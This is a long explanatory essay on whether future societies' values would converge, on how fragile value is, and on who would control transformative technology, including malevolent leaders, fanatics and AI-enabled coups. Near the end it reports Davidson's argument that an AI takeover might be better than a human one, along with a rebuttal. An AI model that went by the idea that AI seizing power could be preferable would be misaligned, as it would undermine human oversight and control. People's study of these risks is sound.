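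Other realists appeal to reason. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that concern for everyone's good, including that of strangers, is hard to explain as an adaptation. People may have reached it by thinking, as they reached advanced mathematics. If so, Darwin's bee-like people might also reason their way out of killing their brothers, and very different societies could reach the same values. But people may find it hard to act on a principle that their evolved wishes do not support. Singer has convinced many readers that people in rich countries should give much more to the distant poor, but far fewer of them give that much.

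### If values depend on the people who hold them

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on what people care about, so they do not have to worry that the moral truth will motivate no one. But they have less reason to expect different people to agree. On the simplest version of subjectivism, later people would converge on accurate values only if they came to want what the person judging them wants now. People today want different things, so later people could not match all of them.

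Idealised values leave more room for agreement, since people who disagree now might agree after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think there are too many "free parameters", or questions that reflection would leave open. They imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and so believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. These two would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. Most of the experiences that might be possible have never occurred. If there are no moral facts, nothing in the experiences themselves would settle how valuable each one is.

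Most people are not utilitarians, so whole societies would have to settle even more questions than utilitarians would to reach the same values. They might disagree about whether anything besides welfare matters, how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

Shared human nature might narrow the range of values that different societies would reach. Perhaps everyone would come to favour the states of mind that people find most attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people already value sad films and gruelling exercise, and that someone can crave an experience without thinking it valuable. Other people hope that reflection would lead them to want everyone else to get whatever those others want. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this prediction, comparing it to a six-year-old's certainty that he and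 a classmate will be best friends forever.

This comparison is a little unfair, because people with very different tastes could still want one another to get what they want. But that desire would lead them to accommodate one another's values, perhaps by trading, rather than to share them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt a popular middle position, that all humans would converge while aliens and AI systems would not. They think shared human preferences are too weak to produce exact agreement, so something about the world itself would have to lead people to the same values, and it would probably lead other beings there too. Their argument is convincing about exact agreement but less so about rough agreement, because societies might all reject torture while disagreeing about the best kind of joy. How bad that would be depends on how much value is lost when societies' values differ slightly.

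### Choosing how to reflect

Anyone who appeals to idealised values also needs a standard for reflecting well. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which discusses this problem at greater length. Carlsmith finds idealised values an attractive way to make sense of moral mistakes but doubts that there is a neutral way to define them.

Carlsmith points out that a being who knew everything would hardly resemble a human, so knowing everything relevant may be a poor standard for good reflection. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines and cannot explain why to his present self. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The larger mind might have noticed something precious or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith cannot tell which just from the fact that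 it knows more.

He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would call it insight. Whether to count reading the novel as part of good reflection depends partly on how much altruism matters.

Each person's present wishes may be a poor guide to how they should reflect, because people often have conflicting wishes about this too, and some would choose a method that protected their errors from scrutiny. Letting their idealised wishes decide is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. Requiring that people approve of the method after using it would not help much, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing.

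Whole societies face the same difficulty. The Buddhist and liberal societies that disagree about righteous anger could agree to reflect before either changed its children. The Buddhists might insist on calm, since they think anger distorts judgement, while the liberals might insist on listening to angry victims, since they think calm people overlook injustice. Each side would choose a method that favours its existing values. They could try both methods, but if the results differed, they would have to decide which to trust.

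Carlsmith concludes that people eventually have to choose some of their values instead of discovering them, but he thinks some choices are better than others. Hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake by his own standards. A society could likewise avoid whatever nearly every reasonable form of reflection rejects, even if it could not find a single best set of values.

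One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that betting on convergence despite doubts about it makes sense only for people who have no firm values yet. The case for the bet is that if there is no convergence, no outcome is better than another, so nothing is lost. But an abolitionist who let an obscure process of reflection decide whether slavery should continue could lose something he had good reason, by his own lights, to fight for.

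### Advice from superintelligent AI

So far humans have done all the reflecting, and they may not be good at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that even the greatest human philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs. A superintelligence might do better. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that evolution produced philosophical ability while selecting for something else, whereas people will probably train AI systems for that ability more directly.

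Others are less hopeful. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks that finite beings can only do so much to make sense of their situation, and that many philosophical debates will therefore never end. If he is right, a superintelligence might not end them either, since it would also be finite. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith writes that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them, and he wants them to approach these questions as humans would. Commenters on the essay worried that AI systems might be worse at philosophy than at other things, and that very many philosophies could count as human-like.

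Good advice would still remove many mistakes. The parliament in Rini's example could learn whether more trusting children would be easier to cheat. But it would have to decide how much extra fraud to accept in exchange for a friendlier country. Advisers could settle that only if there were a moral fact about it or the members already agreed on what mattered. Two parliaments might also use advisers that different companies had trained in different ways.

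People might not want advice about their values. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. They also imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for their partner and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer favour their partner over strangers. Few people would give the money to strangers because of that suspicion. An adviser could try to explain the argument, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

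Wealth might make people more willing to do good. A person can enjoy only so many houses, so someone who became a million times richer might spend most of the extra money on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this somewhat plausible, but some selfish wishes, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, have no obvious limit. They estimate that billionaires now give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn each year. That figure is weak evidence about a much richer world, and even generous people might spend their money on the wrong things.

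Altruistic values could also spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, so their descendants could eventually own most of the world's wealth. But patient fanatics could save just as much. The process would also be slow, so the first group able to steer moral development might make its choice long before that wealth had built up.

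## When other values look worthless and when they look horrifying

If societies would still disagree after long reflection, it matters whether each would find the other's future merely worthless or horrifying. Suppose someone cares about friendship and learning. To her, a planet of solitary beings who feel and learn nothing would be no better than bare rock. A planet where courts torture thieves and crowds applaud this as just would be worse, though she might still find things to admire there, since people there could have friends and good universities.

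The risk of a worthless future and the risk of a cruel one call for different precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that any society has a 30 per cent chance of building something splendid, a 60 per cent chance of building something worthless and a 10 per cent chance of turning cruel. If one society controls everything, the chance that anything splendid will exist is 30 per cent. If ten societies share the territory and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one builds something splendid is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the chance that at least one turns cruel also rises, from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), although each cruel society would hold only a tenth of the territory. Sharing the territory doesn't change the expected amount of splendour or cruelty. It will therefore appeal to someone who mainly fears that nothing good will exist, and much less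 to someone who thinks that no amount of torture is tolerable.

The obvious precaution against cruelty is a rule that binds everyone, such as a ban on torture, and someone strong enough to enforce it. Rules work less well against worthless values, because nobody can require a good they have not thought of, and a long list of compulsory goods could stop people from finding better ones.

### How one missing value could empty the future

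Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have inherited human values in detail. He describes three minds that each have nearly all of those values. The first lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. The second wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it really has. The third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the third mind is possible.

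He claims only that more than one omission would be this damaging, not that every omission would. Carlsmith mentions a reply by the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. A mind that shared every human value except a liking for spicy food would presumably build a future that most people enjoyed.

Yudkowsky would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it will exist only if someone with the power to create it wants it. This is his answer to the open-minded view that aliens could find great value in goals of their own, and that humans should not impose their prejudices on the galaxy. He thinks that even boredom is an accident of human evolution, and that most possible minds would try new things only while searching was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

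This argument applies better to minds built from scratch than to human descendants, who will inherit boredom unless someone removes it. But a government might remove it out of kindness. The parliament in Rini's example could pay for an edit that spares children from restlessness, and their grandchildren might then live the same pleasant day for eighty years without minding. Yudkowsky would probably think those lives largely wasted. They would still be conscious lives in which people loved their families, though, so it seems wrong to call them no better than bare rock. Some of Carlsmith's friends also see nothing wrong with repeating the best experiences forever, or with having them inside a machine.

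### Which moral views demand a near-perfect future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue more generally that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, which means that someone should prefer having it for certain to tossing a coin between the best feasible future and extinction. They then consider which futures are likely if people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is "fussy" if very few of these futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are.

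They test these views on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal suffers. Most people would probably choose a guarantee of this future over the coin toss. But its inhabitants might own digital minds whose moral claims they do not recognise. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. If only pleasure matters, they may be wasting resources on rich and varied lives when simple machines could experience far more bliss. If other things matter too, a society that built those machines instead would be making the opposite mistake. These errors might go unnoticed, because none of them need make anyone in the society unhappy.

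Some fussy views hold that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so even people who filled every reachable galaxy would have to devote nearly everything to almost exactly the right thing.

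On other views, value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so in practice these views behave like the proportional ones. A view can be easier to satisfy if the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for people to get near. Even then, how easy it is to satisfy depends a lot on how the view combines good things with bad ones.

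Suppose someone scores the good things and the bad things separately, with a limit of 1 on each score, and then subtracts. If a utopia around one star scores 0.5 for good things, an equal amount of bad things scores 0.5 too. A civilisation might fill every star system it can reach with happiness, except for one star system's worth of misery. Its good things score almost 1, but its bad things subtract 0.5, so it falls just short of being mostly great. This view is fussy because a future can be mostly great only if it has almost nothing bad in it.

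Someone could instead subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying the ceiling. This view is much easier to satisfy, because happiness can outweigh a good deal of misery. But it strangely implies that a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equal misery would cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction, and that adding one utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. If there is also no limit on how bad things can be, a small risk of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction might be preferable on this view.

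These arguments count against easygoing views, but they also make fussy views look odd. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it seems bizarre to prefer a very slim chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of an extraordinarily good one. Someone could reasonably be more confident of that judgement than of any theory about ceilings. Their analysis also covers only views that can rank every pair of options and give each future a number, which excludes the view that some futures cannot be compared.

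A fussy view does not imply that most futures are worthless in Yudkowsky's sense. A future with one per cent of the best feasible value might contain billions of wonderful lives, while a universe of paperclips would contain none. People in the first future would have missed a great opportunity, but they would still have good reason to be glad they existed.

### Whether to multiply or average

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten factors and a society gets each of them 70 per cent right. If the factors are multiplied, about 2.8 per cent of the possible value remains (0.7¹⁰), compared with 70 per cent if they are averaged. The version of the essay that Forethought published with full notes gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98,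 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02, almost entirely because of the 0.03.

The essay also describes a toy model in which each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the mean value of a future is about 0.03 (1/2⁵). A future better than three-quarters of the rest scores only 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score about 0.48 or more. Assuming independence makes these results gloomier, because a society careful enough to treat animals well would probably also treat digital minds better than average. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the mean would be one-sixth, or about 0.17, so a realistic figure is probably between 0.03 and 0.17.

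Multiplying makes sense when one factor determines how much the others are worth. The total happiness of a population is the number of people times their average happiness, so it is zero if either is zero. Consciousness may work the same way, since a feast that nobody experiences does not seem even half as good as a real one. Averaging makes more sense when goods count separately. A library in one country does not lose its value because another country has no music. If one planet in ten gets everything right and the other nine are worthless, about a tenth of the possible value remains, but less remains if the other nine are horrifying.

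Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives are going well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. Their wellbeing may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well. This is some evidence that factors interact. But under the product model, a very low score on any factor leaves almost no value, and an ordinary life is worth much more than that.

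A mixed model seems more plausible than either extreme. If two of the ten factors are essential and the other eight are averaged, a society that gets each factor 70 per cent right keeps about 34 per cent of the value (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Multiplying all ten factors also makes the result depend on how people count them. Splitting freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, each 70 per cent right, would reduce the total from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent even though nothing in the world had changed.

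The post *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the sum of human values and some unrelated goal. It concludes that the AI would still create a good world, provided that pursuing the other goal could take away only a little of what humans value. On this account, values are fairly robust once someone has specified all of them, and the danger is leaving one out at the start. If that is right, a society that added an odd but undemanding value, such as reverence for cats, to its old ones would probably do less damage than one that deleted an old value.

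### Whether people are aliens to one another

Yudkowsky worries about minds very unlike human ones. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning should make us worry about other people. Two goals can favor the same ordinary choices but conflict when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Under nearly every theory, charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, while a religious morality might lead to everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

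This argument applies to humans as well as to aliens and AI systems. Two classical utilitarians who disagreed slightly about what pleasure is might each think the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Someone who took the argument far enough could not trust anyone else with the future. She could not even trust herself after reading a book or falling in love, because her values might have changed a little. Carlsmith thinks some common assumptions about AI risk lead towards this view, though he does not hold it himself.

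One reply is that people share bodies, genes, kinds of brain and ways of growing up, so their ideals may never diverge very far. Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown how much similarity is enough. Classical utilitarians often think like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Even so, Carlsmith believes very many people would create a future far better than a universe full of paperclips. Shared human nature is a good reason to doubt that most people's ideal futures would be worthless to one another, but it does not show that those futures would be nearly as good as possible by one another's standards.

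Another reply starts from tolerance. The argument is frightening largely because it imagines one person arranging the whole universe to suit her goals. People have never shared the same goals, but they can live together partly because laws and rivals keep anyone from having unlimited power. A tolerant person would also let others live as they liked, even if she could stop them. Her mistakes about what is valuable would then do less damage, because other people could still pursue what she had overlooked.

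A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the related point that if new people with different values always made the world worse for those already in it, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive. The reader doubted that any one person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in a world of 8 billion, despite having a larger share of power. This is convincing as long as the newcomers trade and keep the peace, and the reader made an exception for newcomers who were warlike or allied against everyone else.

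A variety of values does not guarantee that anything good exists. Carlsmith imagines a world where one group of AI systems wants only staples and another wants only thumbtacks. They might trade peacefully forever without creating anything a human would care about. People who value other things would need enough power to protect those things.

### Cruelty as a moral ideal

It is easier to tolerate a neighbouring planet that is dull than one where people torture children because they think it right. *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a science fiction novella written partly to illustrate ideas about the nature of morality, describes a human expedition that meets two alien species.

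The humans call the first species the Babyeaters. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, adults have about a hundred children each and eat almost all of them. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest and scream. The custom began when early farmers could not feed all their young. Tribes that killed most of their children raised stronger survivors, and these tribes punished parents who secretly spared their own children. The emotions that enforced this rule later came to support honour and friendship too. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means eating children, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. They could now use technology to have only one child each, but they refuse because they have come to value the sacrifice itself. In some of their stories, the monsters are aliens who do not eat their children.

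The second species, the Super Happy People, want to end suffering and would alter human minds to do it. They think humans need correcting for letting their children feel pain, much as humans think the Babyeaters need correcting. Each species can therefore believe it ought to stop what another is doing.

The three cases are not equally bad. The Babyeaters' victims object, so the case against eating them does not depend on an outsider's tastes. Once the Super Happy People had finished their work, nobody would be in pain. Humans could complain that the aliens had changed them by force and destroyed something valuable, but the loss itself would be closer to worthlessness than to horror. A contributor to the fan wiki All The Tropes disputes even that, arguing in *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* that the Super Happy People have friends, create things and make discoveries, so the usual objections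 to a life of mere pleasure do not apply to them.

Some human moral thinkers have also believed that suffering can be good in itself when it is just. Immanuel Kant wrote that even if the people of an island agreed to break up their society and leave, they should first execute the last murderer in prison. The execution would make no one safer, but it would give the murderer what he deserved. Thomas Aquinas held that the blessed in heaven see the torments of the damned and rejoice in them, though only because they see in them divine justice and their own deliverance.

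Belief in deserved punishment need not lead to atrocities. Kant thought that a penalty should match the crime, and he forbade abusing the prisoner. The belief becomes far more dangerous when people consider an offence infinitely grave, or count mere disbelief as a crime. A sadistic ruler might be satisfied with a few victims, but a fanatic who thinks that suffering is just has a reason to inflict it on everyone he considers guilty. The Babyeaters also punish anyone who shows mercy, so their custom is hard to change because whoever speaks against it becomes the next target. If people with such values were the first to steer moral development, they might write rules that bind everyone and forbid mercy.

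### Which of these futures are realistic

Future people could hold an enormous range of values. Danaher gives the example of a world that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He sets it aside as implausible and tries to narrow the range using theories about what is good and research on moral psychology. Moral foundations theory, for example, proposes that human morality has five or six basic dimensions, which might limit how far a society's values can move.

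Hopster's *Future value change* (2022) proposes a stricter test, on which a change in values is realistic only if there is some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. But he thinks fixed lists of goods are too narrow. Sustainability became a widely accepted value only in the late twentieth century. In England, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, and now hardly anyone does.

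Cruelty in the name of justice passes Hopster's test easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. They blame this on prevailing moral beliefs, not a lack of resources. The historian Ian Morris, whose theory Danaher describes, gives more weight to economics. On his account, farming societies came to see inequality as right because they depended on manual labour, often by slaves. If Morris is correct, values that now seem gone for good might return in an economy that rewarded them.

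There is much less support for the idea that a human society would choose something wholly worthless. No society has ever devoted itself to paperclips or knee-scratching. Such a future would probably need another cause, such as the badly designed AI that Yudkowsky fears. There is more support for partial losses of value. In one of three simplified future societies that Danaher sketches, machines do all the important thinking and people come to value leisure, games and idleness. People who no longer need to solve problems have less reason to admire those who can. Someone who values achievement might consider this a sad waste, but a world of happy people playing games would still have some value.

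Hopster also advises people who want to guide decisions to look first for the most harmful changes, and then ask whether they are realistic. He borrows this approach from the debate about climate risk. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would be overturned this century. Hopster thinks it should probably count as a realistic possibility anyway, and the harm would be great. The same approach would put cruelty near the top of the list even if it were unlikely. But it may lead people to overlook worthlessness, because the absence of something good is harder to notice than cruelty.

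Precedent is also a weaker guide to a society that can steer its moral development. People in all past societies had roughly the same moral psychology, including boredom and some capacity for pity. If people learned to edit those traits, they could adopt values that no earlier society could have held.

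## Who would get the tools first

Values can shape the future only if someone who holds them can steer it. That person or group will already have won a contest, perhaps a race between countries to develop the tools or a struggle within one country to control them. The contest might favour people with better or worse values than average, or values might have no effect on who wins.

Suppose half the contenders are good, meaning they have values we endorse. If winning is unrelated to values, the chance of a good winner is one half. If each of the other contenders is twice as likely to win as each good one, that chance falls to one third. More generally, if a share g of the contenders is good and each of the others is r times as likely to win as each good one, the chance of a good winner is g ÷ (g + r(1 − g)).

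The share of contenders who start with good values matters as much as the ratio. If only one contender in ten has good values, the chance of a good winner is 10 per cent when values make no difference, and only about 18 per cent when each good contender is twice as likely to win as each of the others. On the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy, hardly any contender would have good enough values, so no realistic ratio would help much. The ratio has more effect on the risk of a cruel winner. If one contender in twenty is cruel, and each cruel contender is five times as likely to win as each of the others, the chance of a cruel winner is about 21 per cent.

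The ratio depends on how much more likely people with bad values are to try for power, and to succeed when they try. The best evidence would be a record of everyone who tried, including those who failed, with assessments of their values made before the outcome was known. If cruel people were as common among the losers as among the winners, cruelty would not have helped anyone win. Biographies of dictators cannot settle this, because they leave out the cruel people who failed and the kind people who never tried.

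### Ruthless people and fanatics

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give reasons to think that the contest favours malevolent people. By this they mean people who score very highly on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Such people often crave power and fame, so they are more likely to compete. Their traits may also help them win, especially in unstable countries, where anyone reluctant to murder or betray a rival is at a disadvantage. The paper cites research suggesting that malevolent people might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders.

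Althaus and Baumann's main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had his men film the executions of people who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched the film over and over. But Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Power also tends to corrupt, so some dictators may have been kinder before they won. If so, selection matters less, but even a good contender might not stay good after winning.

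Some autocrats have governed fairly well. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev. Marcus Aurelius inherited his throne, and Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party. Perhaps people who gain power in these ways tend to have better values than people who seize it, though five examples are far too few to show this.

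Recognising malevolent contenders and stopping them would help, but people have often failed to do so. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists usually measure malevolent traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those with enough self-control to avoid prison and the therapist's office, where researchers might have studied them.

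Cruelty in office might also be a poor guide to a ruler's values. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition") argues that any ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to stay in power, whatever he values. Such rulers probably still love their families and want their countries to prosper. If that is right, a ruler with nothing left to fear might behave much better than history suggests. But some people enjoy frightening others, and a ruler who has spent decades crushing rivals may have come to like it.

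*What is malevolence* argues that even if the people controlling very powerful AI were typical, the ordinary level of malevolent traits in the population would be enough to create a real danger. It adds that people in power are likely to be substantially worse than typical.

*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they possess the truth, see the world as a struggle between good and evil, and will use any means to win it. Fanatics need not be selfish or sadistic. The authors attribute 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 69 per cent of the total, to fanatical actors, although they are unsure about many of their classifications. They estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people alive today are fanatics, roughly 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population. That estimate relies mostly on surveys about support for ideological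 violence, and many people who express support for violence would never commit any.

Fanatics have often been good at seizing power. Lenin and Mao took it by force, and Hitler tried a coup before gaining power another way. A fanatic has a strong reason to attempt a coup, since he cannot accept sharing power with people he considers evil, and his followers may be willing to die for him. Even so, the essay suggests that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt coups. Its greater concern is what they would do after winning. If one contender in ten is a fanatic, and each fanatic is twice as likely to win as each of the others, the chance of a fanatical winner is about 18 per cent. That is a large risk if the winner might torture people who disagree with him.

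Some readers thought the essay blamed the wrong thing. One argued that the danger comes from large differences in power, pointing out that the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions and still killed enormous numbers of people. Someone replied that the values of the powerful matter too, since the United States had an overwhelming advantage from about 1990 to 2015, an unusually peaceful period. The critic answered that values can drift, so nobody should rely on a powerful group remaining kind. His answer applies especially to people who can change their own values, since they might alter the traits that made them safe.

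Another comment, under *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* on a different forum, cited the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The writer argued that people who see their own outlook as rational and benevolent can also support mass violence. This complicates the model above, because liberals who divide the contenders into good and bad will probably put themselves among the good and may be wrong.

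### Coups that need few supporters

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country, and they fall if enough of those people refuse. AI systems that could fight, administer and police would make those people unnecessary. *AI-enabled coups*, which announces a longer report on the subject, describes this danger as comparable in importance to that of AI systems seizing power for themselves. It suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI, probably the United States, and expand from there.

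If AI makes it possible to take power without a mass movement, a plotter would not need to be a gifted demagogue but would need access to the most capable AI systems. Executives and security officials have that access, while most fanatics do not. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* also suggests that AI might allow nearly bloodless coups that rely on manipulation, which might tempt people who would never order a massacre. The typical plotter might then be less cruel than the revolutionaries of the last century.

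But coups might also become more likely, so less cruel leaders would not necessarily make the world safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a successful coup rises from 5 to 20 per cent while the chance that its leader is cruel falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The chance of ending up with a cruel ruler then doubles, from 3 to 6 per cent.

AI systems might also take power themselves, and some people think that would be better than a human takeover. In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would, partly because people fall so far short of those standards. That depends largely on whether developers can give their systems the values they intend.

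The comparison also depends on which people or AI systems would seize power. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* noted that any person or AI system that seized the world would probably have much worse values than the average one. People's values may also vary less than the values AI systems turn out to have. If values were scored out of 100, people might average 50 and AI systems 60, while the worst tenth of people average 40 and the worst tenth of AI systems average 10. If only those worst tenths ever seized power, a human takeover would be better, even though the average AI system has better values than the average person.

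### Open societies and rich ones

There is more reason for optimism about which society will get the tools than about who within it will control them. According to *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, liberal democracies produce about three-quarters of the world's economic output, while the three authoritarian states it considers clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) produce about 0.5 per cent.

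Dogmatism also hampers research. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists who fled from them helped their enemies. Talented people still tend to move to freer countries. More than 70 per cent of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there. Free countries also form alliances more easily, since fanatics of different kinds usually regard one another as enemies. These advantages build up over time, so the later the decisive technology arrives, the more they favour open societies.

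Closed societies have ways around these handicaps. The Soviet Union let its weapons scientists think freely about physics while it enforced doctrine elsewhere, and a government that cannot invent a technology may be able to steal it. Authoritarian states also spend more of their money on their armed forces than full democracies, which spend about 40 per cent less.

An open society could also get the tools first and then lose public control of them. One commenter argued that if the United States were first to build superintelligent AI, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a company's chief executive or board would make the decisions. The commenter thought it quite plausible that the government would assert some control in time. If an open society had an 80 per cent chance of getting the tools first, and a 50 per cent chance of then keeping them under public control,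 the chance of both would be only 40 per cent.

Wealth is another reason for hope, because steerers who already have all they want for themselves may spend the rest on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill have doubts about this, partly because of the 6 per cent figure for billionaires' giving mentioned earlier. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they compare the roughly $50 billion that billionaires give away each year with the $800 billion they would earn if their $16 trillion or so of wealth returned 5 per cent a year after inflation. Richer people do not generally give away a noticeably larger share of their money than others do, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

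These figures are rough, since they depend on the assumed rate of return and some billionaires may be saving their fortunes to give away later. But billionaires are relevant here because they have already won one contest for resources and some lead AI companies.

The argument has a further weakness when applied to who decides what later people will value. A ruler could easily be generous with money and still decide what everyone will believe. If he has more money than he could ever use, he loses little by making everyone else rich. But he might lose something he cares about far more by letting their children reject his religion.

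Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with the idea that people who trust their own values should try to get the tools first. They imagine someone who has a billionth of all the power in the world, in a future where nobody's values converge. If she devotes her life to gaining power and ends up with a hundred times as much, she might raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be worth if she controlled everything. If many people's values would converge in good conditions, she could probably do more by helping humanity survive and reach those conditions. Another problem is that most people who join the race, including the fanatics, will be equally sure that their own values are good.

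### One ruler, a small elite, or everyone alive

The number of people who share the decision also affects whose values are considered. Suppose one person in a million would recognise what is best and want to bring it about. This is roughly the smallest minority Moorhouse and MacAskill think worth considering. A dictator picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a person. A group of 300, about the size of Lewis's ruling minority, has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including one. An electorate of 100 million would include about a hundred, and the whole of humanity about eight thousand.

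A small minority can be outvoted even when it is included, so it would do better if it could bargain. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people want the pleasant common-sense utopia described earlier, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. If a simple majority decided, it could ban the minority's project everywhere, perhaps just because most people found it strange. A broad electorate might therefore waste much of the variety that makes it better than a dictator.

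Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover paid him not to, and fanatics would find it easier than most people to make such threats credible. A single world ruler would have no rivals to threaten or give in to. But nobody could restrain him if he was cruel, and it would be very risky to let the future depend on one person's character.

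A small elite is safer than a dictator in some ways, since its members can object to one another's plans and some of them may be decent. But they will often have similar backgrounds, and they may have gained power by the same ruthless methods. If a company's directors got the tools, for example, they might disagree about strategy without asking whether people like them should be deciding.

Large numbers of voters can correct one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and each has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all share one mistaken assumption, they will all be wrong, however many of them vote. Voters from one country and one generation share many assumptions. They may also vote to show loyalty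 to a party instead of thinking about the question.

A broad international body would draw on more cultures, so its members would probably share fewer mistakes. The Buddhists and liberals who disagree about righteous anger would at least have to hear each other's reasons. But governments usually choose who sits on such bodies, and some would send people who represented only the ruler. If the body needed wide agreement to act, a fanatical member could not impose its values on the others, though it could block a ban on cruelty. The body might also find it hard to agree on any plan, which would protect well against a terrible one but let moral drift continue.

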